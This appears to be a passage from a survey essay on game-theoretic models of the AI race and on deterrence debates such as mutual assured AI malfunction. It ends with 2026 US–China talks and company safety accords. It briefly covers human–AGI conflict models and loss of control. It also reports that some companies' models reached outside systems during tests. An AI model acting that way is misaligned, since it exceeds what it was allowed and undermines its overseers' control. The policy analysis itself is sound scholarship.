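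The expected cost, c, is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. If the loss is 20, a 4 per cent chance gives a c of 0.8 and a 6 per cent chance gives 1.2. Two people who differ only on whether the chance is 4 or 6 per cent will therefore disagree about which game the developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe and see how the result changes.

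Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Each country's payoff depends on which country develops AGI first. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

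The three researchers work at RAND, where Flood and Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma. They describe their model as "mathematically neutral" and hope policymakers can use it to compare strategies, though they say it leaves out much of the complexity of the real race. But they assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so the model can't be neutral between building AGI and not building it. It leaves out the case in which neither country builds it, just as the British memorandum of 1903 left out the case in which neither power built a railway.

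*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, explicitly follows the example of early nuclear game theory. Root begins with a single Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding existential risks that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation. Repeated play can support cooperation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so its harmful effect here presumably depends on other features of the model, such as the new weapons.

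### Firms that can watch each other

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why firms with that preference might still fail to stop.

In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3 per cent and carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster. The firm continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the monthly risk passes 3 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

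If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. But if firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both continue until a disaster occurs, because neither expects its own stopping to bring a quick response.

When each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster news can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At moderate levels of trust, greater transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and still greater transparency can then restore it.

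*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Stopping no longer removes the risk immediately, because technology that is already ahead stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits grow by about 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by about 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety. Both firms therefore prefer to slow down together if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is higher than the 5 percentage points of growth they would give up. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 10 points, half of its own 20 per cent, and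 its rival's progress still lowers its profits.

If the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, the equilibria depend on its size. When the risk is below 5 per cent a year, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria, as in the assurance game. Above 10 per cent, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced.

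These thresholds reflect only the firms' profits. The two firms would accept a risk of 4 per cent a year, which adds up to about one chance in three over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier if firms also cared about losses to everyone else.

They then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. With the same numbers, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. In the middle range of risk, keeping pace with safety can therefore be an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this delay.

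### Results that change with the assumptions

This conclusion about openness nearly reverses the one from 2013. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. The earlier model also concerns information about the teams' capabilities, while the later one concerns information about the firms' actions. Neither result therefore supports a general rule for or against openness.

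The effect of the number of competitors is a little more reliable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. This matches most of Armstrong and colleagues' results, but not their result for teams that each know only their own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

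In several models, competition is also less dangerous when losing matters less, and a large shared risk can turn a contest into a problem of trust. The agreement between models is a good reason to take both ideas seriously, but it is not independent confirmation. Nearly all the researchers assume that finishing first brings a large reward, that safety measures slow development, and that players calculate their own advantage. If one of those assumptions is wrong, most of the models will be wrong in the same way.

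### What researchers have measured

Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate enmity, capability or the chance of disaster from data. The numbers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are also illustrative. For one graph, Fudenberg and Koh chose how steeply risk rises so that the result would fall between their two thresholds. Abraham and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but their game depends on how much more the first country gets than the second, which can't be worked out from a forecast of the total.

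*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives more specific numbers. It divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk that a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize, and calculates the size of each during a *takeoff*, a period of very rapid AI progress. By its own account, only the division and the sizes are new, and the mechanisms are familiar. The sizes come from calibration, or choosing a model's parameters to fit certain figures, and nobody has figures from a completed takeoff.

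There is some evidence for the modellers' assumption that safety precautions can slow a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. This does not establish how much a given precaution slows development. Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

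Experiments provide measurements of a different kind. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions save money and advance faster, but risk a setback that harms only themselves. The more often they skip precautions, the greater the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people played a race of this general kind. If p is the chance that a player who always chooses the unsafe option loses everything at the end, a player who always makes the same choice can expect:

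| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

If players can choose only between these two strategies, both choose the unsafe one when p is below about 51.5 per cent. Above about 92.1 per cent, both choose the safe one. In between, either outcome is an equilibrium. These thresholds are high because the prize is large and a safe player almost always loses it to an unsafe one.

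Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, which fits the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. This is better evidence than a calculation alone. But the experimenters set the prize and the risk, so the result is evidence of how people respond to a given game, not of whether AI companies are playing it. Players in an experiment also risk far less than companies or governments do.

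### Firms, states and AI systems as players

Armstrong and colleagues modelled development teams. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, but they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues modelled countries and assumed that governments guide their firms' choices, but they acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races. None of the three groups gave firms and governments separate choices in the same game.

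The omission matters because a government can change the game its firms are playing. In the accident-cost example, a fine of more than 1 for being fast would make care the dominant strategy for any value of c. But if the two developers were in different countries, each government could fine only its own developer, and might not want to handicap it. The governments would then be playing their own game, with payoffs that need not match the firms'.

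AI systems are rarely players in race models. In most of these models, AI is a product that either works or causes a disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the companies in a race with safe and unsafe options, and tended to follow more extreme policies than people did. Even in this experiment, the language models represented developers, not a third party with its own aims.

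*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post, describes formal models of strategic interaction between people and AGI as almost non-existent. It names one exception, a paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in which people and AGI each attack first because they expect the other to attack. The post compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if each side would hold back once it was sure the other would not attack, the game is closer to Schelling's householder and burglar, and reassurance could prevent the fight.

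## Race games and deterrence arguments in AI policy, 2017–2026

The policy debate about AI competition has relied more on borrowed concepts and Cold War analogies than on solved models. It began in 2017 with a claim that did not depend on game theory, Russian President Vladimir Putin's statement that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". That year China also set a goal of leading by 2030.

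Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if no race was under way. They distinguished this risk from the risks of a real race, such as developers cutting corners on safety, which Armstrong and colleagues had modelled. The worry about language fits the assurance game, where a false story about a rival's intentions can start a real race.

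Writers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, questioned the analogy itself. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity, and predicts many overlapping races instead of a single contest between two countries. *Killer Apps* (2019) says the arms-race story gets AI's risks wrong and creates new ones.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that many American policymakers and think tanks treat the contest with China as zero-sum, believing that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. If an AI that nobody controls could ruin both countries, the contest is not zero-sum in the game-theoretic sense, because both can lose. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to a finish line. Coming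 second in such a contest would be much less of a disaster.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known Cold War analogy is *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), the claim that states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider the prospect of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a state that built it alone could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and a state that expects to be stopped has little reason to begin.

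The threatened response escalates from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists but needs care to stay stable. They argue that each side should know how the other would escalate. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify their AI projects, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service by mistake.

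This last condition comes from the ABM Treaty, which left each country's cities exposed. In MAIM, data centres take the place of cities, and burying them would be the destabilising defence.

Assured destruction is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to attack before the rival has attacked anyone. It is closer to the preventive war that Bertrand Russell and others discussed in the 1940s. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell and the American government's serious interest in crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as signs of how states behave when a rival is about to become much stronger. Both cases also count against their argument, because the United States attacked neither the Soviet programme nor the Chinese one. Sabotage by computer is admittedly much less destructive than a nuclear war, but their example of it is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed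 at Iran's uranium enrichment, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also describes the Cold War as more settled than it was, saying that the superpowers came to accept mutual vulnerability and protected it by treaty. But the Pentagon's leaders supported the ABM Treaty partly to gain time for better American defences, and Brendan Green found that American leaders in the 1970s never thought the stalemate permanent. If MAIM did work like assured destruction, both sides would probably keep looking for a way out of it.

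The main argument for MAIM therefore rests on an analogy with nuclear deterrence and informal reasoning about what states would do. It does not specify payoffs or derive an equilibrium. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and rest their case on features of AI. That is a fair defence against critics who only list differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence, but it also means the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work.

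### Seeing the red line

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear explosion is a clear red line that is easy to recognise, and that MAIM lacks such a line. Hendrycks has suggested that the red line for MAIM could be thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons why a foreign government might miss the moment to act. AI takes over research gradually, so no single day's progress would seem to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software may also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may grow after training. Once fully automated research began, the government might have only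 days or weeks to respond.

Poor information also makes unjustified attacks more likely. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance. A rival's spies identify nine in ten of these but wrongly suspect one in ten of the others. Out of 100 projects, they will suspect nine dangerous ones and nine harmless ones, so if the rival attacks every project they suspect, it will be mistaken half the time.

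Inspections could reduce these errors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. It would have to threaten something else to get the inspectors in, which would look a lot like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This is a good argument against demanding precision, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Everyone would notice if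 the American power grid failed, while a company handing a little more of its research to AI each month might attract no attention.

### Would the threat be enough?

Strategists distinguish *deterrence by denial*, which persuades a rival that its plan will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which persuades it that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state, because developers can return to a saved copy of their model and computing hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

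When the prize is large, the threat of sabotage alone deters only if the sabotage is very likely to work. Suppose that, compared with giving up, a successful bid for dominance gains a state 9 and a sabotaged bid loses it 1. If sabotage works with probability s, the expected value of the bid is 9(1 − s) − s, so the threat deters only if s is above 90 per cent. If the saboteur also inflicts a further loss of 8 as punishment whenever it stops the project, s need only be above 50 per cent. Severe punishment can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, but it means attacking things other than the AI project, which raises the risk of war.

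In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. This lowers the cost of a failed bid in the calculation from 1 to 0, so without extra punishment the threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage is certain to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might push a rival towards safer ones, and a rival that tried to protect itself would have less to spend on research. They may be right, but this is a weaker claim than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which told states to expect any superintelligence project to be disabled before it was finished.

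MAIM's threat has one advantage over the threat of mutual ruin. A government gains nothing by retaliating once its cities are lost, but it may save itself by sabotaging a dangerous project. Sabotage is therefore rational as long as the government fears the project more than the war that sabotage might start. If being dominated and fighting a war would be equally bad, sabotage makes sense when it is less likely to cause a war than the project is to lead to domination.

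That comparison depends on keeping escalation under control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up, but warns that if AI projects become hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. Rehman and colleagues also worry about premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of responses would reduce them. Their first point is convincing, but the second assumes that both sides would interpret each step in the same way, which Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers could not count on Hanoi to do.

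It is also unclear whether MAIM describes how governments behave or recommends how they should. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent rivals from racing. MIRI asks why, if so, there has been little sign of threats or sabotage apart from restrictions on chip exports. One possible answer is that governments don't yet believe superintelligence is close. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. That line would be easier to monitor, but states would have to give up more of AI's benefits to respect it.

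### Does racing defeat itself?

In November 2024, Congress's US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this because they think China would notice the project and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) had already made a similar objection but drew a more hopeful conclusion.

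"The Manhattan Trap" accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. It argues that, on those assumptions, a state racing to build superintelligence would have to survive three dangers. First, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Second, the makers could lose control of the AI. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and loss of control is most likely during rapid improvement. Third, even if the makers kept control, a handful of people would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

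Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. These are their illustrative payoffs, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the chance that B holds back, A expects 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing. Restraint is better for A when p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

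The inference depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman say elsewhere that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If that outcome is worth −100 instead, p has to be above about 93 per cent for the inference to hold.

A second example in their paper is closer to this stricter result. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. If the danger of an attack and of tyranny at home raised the risk of building from 10 to 30 per cent, being 70 per cent sure would be enough. The argument that racing is self-defeating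 therefore becomes stronger as the dangers of racing grow, but a government that thinks them small could accept the reasoning and still race.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes another danger of racing, that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

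Opponents of restraint argue that it would hand the lead to whichever rival cheats. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for this reason. They argue that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. Some advocates of an American project add that a coalition of democracies should win the race because an authoritarian government might otherwise dominate the world.

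The strength of this case depends largely on whether a state could hide a project. Katzke and Futerman think it could not, because superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that differ from those used for everyday AI services. They admit this could change if developers learn to train such systems on less hardware or to spread the work over many places. Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal what software it is running, so an agreement to limit the size of data centres is much easier to check than one about what AI may do.

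The size of the lead matters too. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones, and many Americans called on their government to win the race. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational response was to collaborate. Their advice makes sense if racing is unlikely to secure a lasting lead over a close rival. But a narrow gap may also lead the country behind to believe it can catch up, making it less willing to accept limits.

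### Making defeat easier to survive

Researchers at RAND have looked for a policy that relies on neither sabotage nor trust. In September 2025 RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers whose contributors consider whether the greater danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

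Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop the idea of resilience. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they draw on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, but they use a different part of that history. MAIM keeps each side's AI projects vulnerable, as cities were under nuclear deterrence, whereas the "rideout" strategy makes a country better able to withstand a rival's actions, much as Wohlstetter wanted bombers that could survive an attack.

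In the trust dilemma, if resilience to a rival's breakthrough raised a country's payoff for being left behind from −100 to 0, the country would need to be only 11 per cent sure of the rival's restraint, instead of 93 per cent. It could build this resilience alone, without a treaty or inspectors. But if superintelligence would overwhelm any defence, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear it might, resilience would not change the payoff by much.

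### Official language and the US–China dialogue

The commission, an official body, reasoned from a historical analogy when it called for a new Manhattan Project. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman thought the recommendation had not yet had much effect on American military and industrial policy. It is harder to establish whether officials have used any formal model in private. The clearest link between Schelling's ideas and Vietnam is a memorandum that was secret when Bundy wrote it, and public statements about AI may be just as poor a guide to the advice behind them.

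Cold War vocabulary has reached diplomacy. When President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). At the summit, the phrase covered relations in general, including trade, a broader meaning than Schelling's.

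The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese account, which put the next round of talks in November. InfoCom reports that the channel at first had no starting date and that the governments had not said which incidents it would cover.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without anyone's permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

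The channel has the same weakness as the nuclear hotline, because a government that had attacked on purpose could claim the attack was an accident. A warning sent before the damage is more believable, since an attacker would seldom want to give one. The threat of secret sabotage would make the channel less useful, because neither side could be sure that a failure in one of its data centres was an accident.

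On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but did not make clear whether the November round had taken place. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead. That doesn't rule out cooperation on accidents, just as the superpowers agreed on a hotline in 1963 while continuing to build missiles.

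### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to control the pace of AI development. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that his company would match it.

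The exchange resembles the start of Osgood's graduated reciprocation, though this is an interpretation that neither company offered. Anthropic announced its step publicly, presented it as part of a wider policy, and did not wait for an agreement. The risk was small because a company with evaluators in its offices can still compete. Osgood similarly wanted a country to keep its ability to retaliate.

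Other rules of Osgood's remain untested. He wanted the initiator to take a series of steps in different fields and carry out each one on schedule. A pledge to admit evaluators is carried out only when the evaluators are at work. He also wanted the initiator to persist if nobody responded, but OpenAI's quick response meant that this rule was not tested. Amodei's next step, coordination within the industry, requires other companies to agree, so it is closer to a negotiated bargain than a unilateral initiative.

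The exchange is also weaker evidence for Osgood's theory because companies differ from states. Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same government, which could require evaluators at both. A company may also match a rival's safety pledge to keep customers or avoid stricter laws. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so each had its own reasons to welcome outside checks. The same difficulty arises with the nuclear withdrawals of 1991.

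Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give an independent committee of its board oversight of the whole system. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors.

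The accord spread the idea of outside evaluation beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Their pledges came first, but that doesn't prove they led to the accord. Trump had his own reasons to prefer a voluntary arrangement, since he opposed new safety rules and wanted the companies to police themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh want outside evaluators because they would help companies notice sooner when a rival speeds up. The accord could be judged by whether it does the same. Its auditors report to each company's own board, which may help a company discover its own failures but won't warn competitors any sooner unless someone shares the results with them. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could use those meetings to decide what to disclose to one another.
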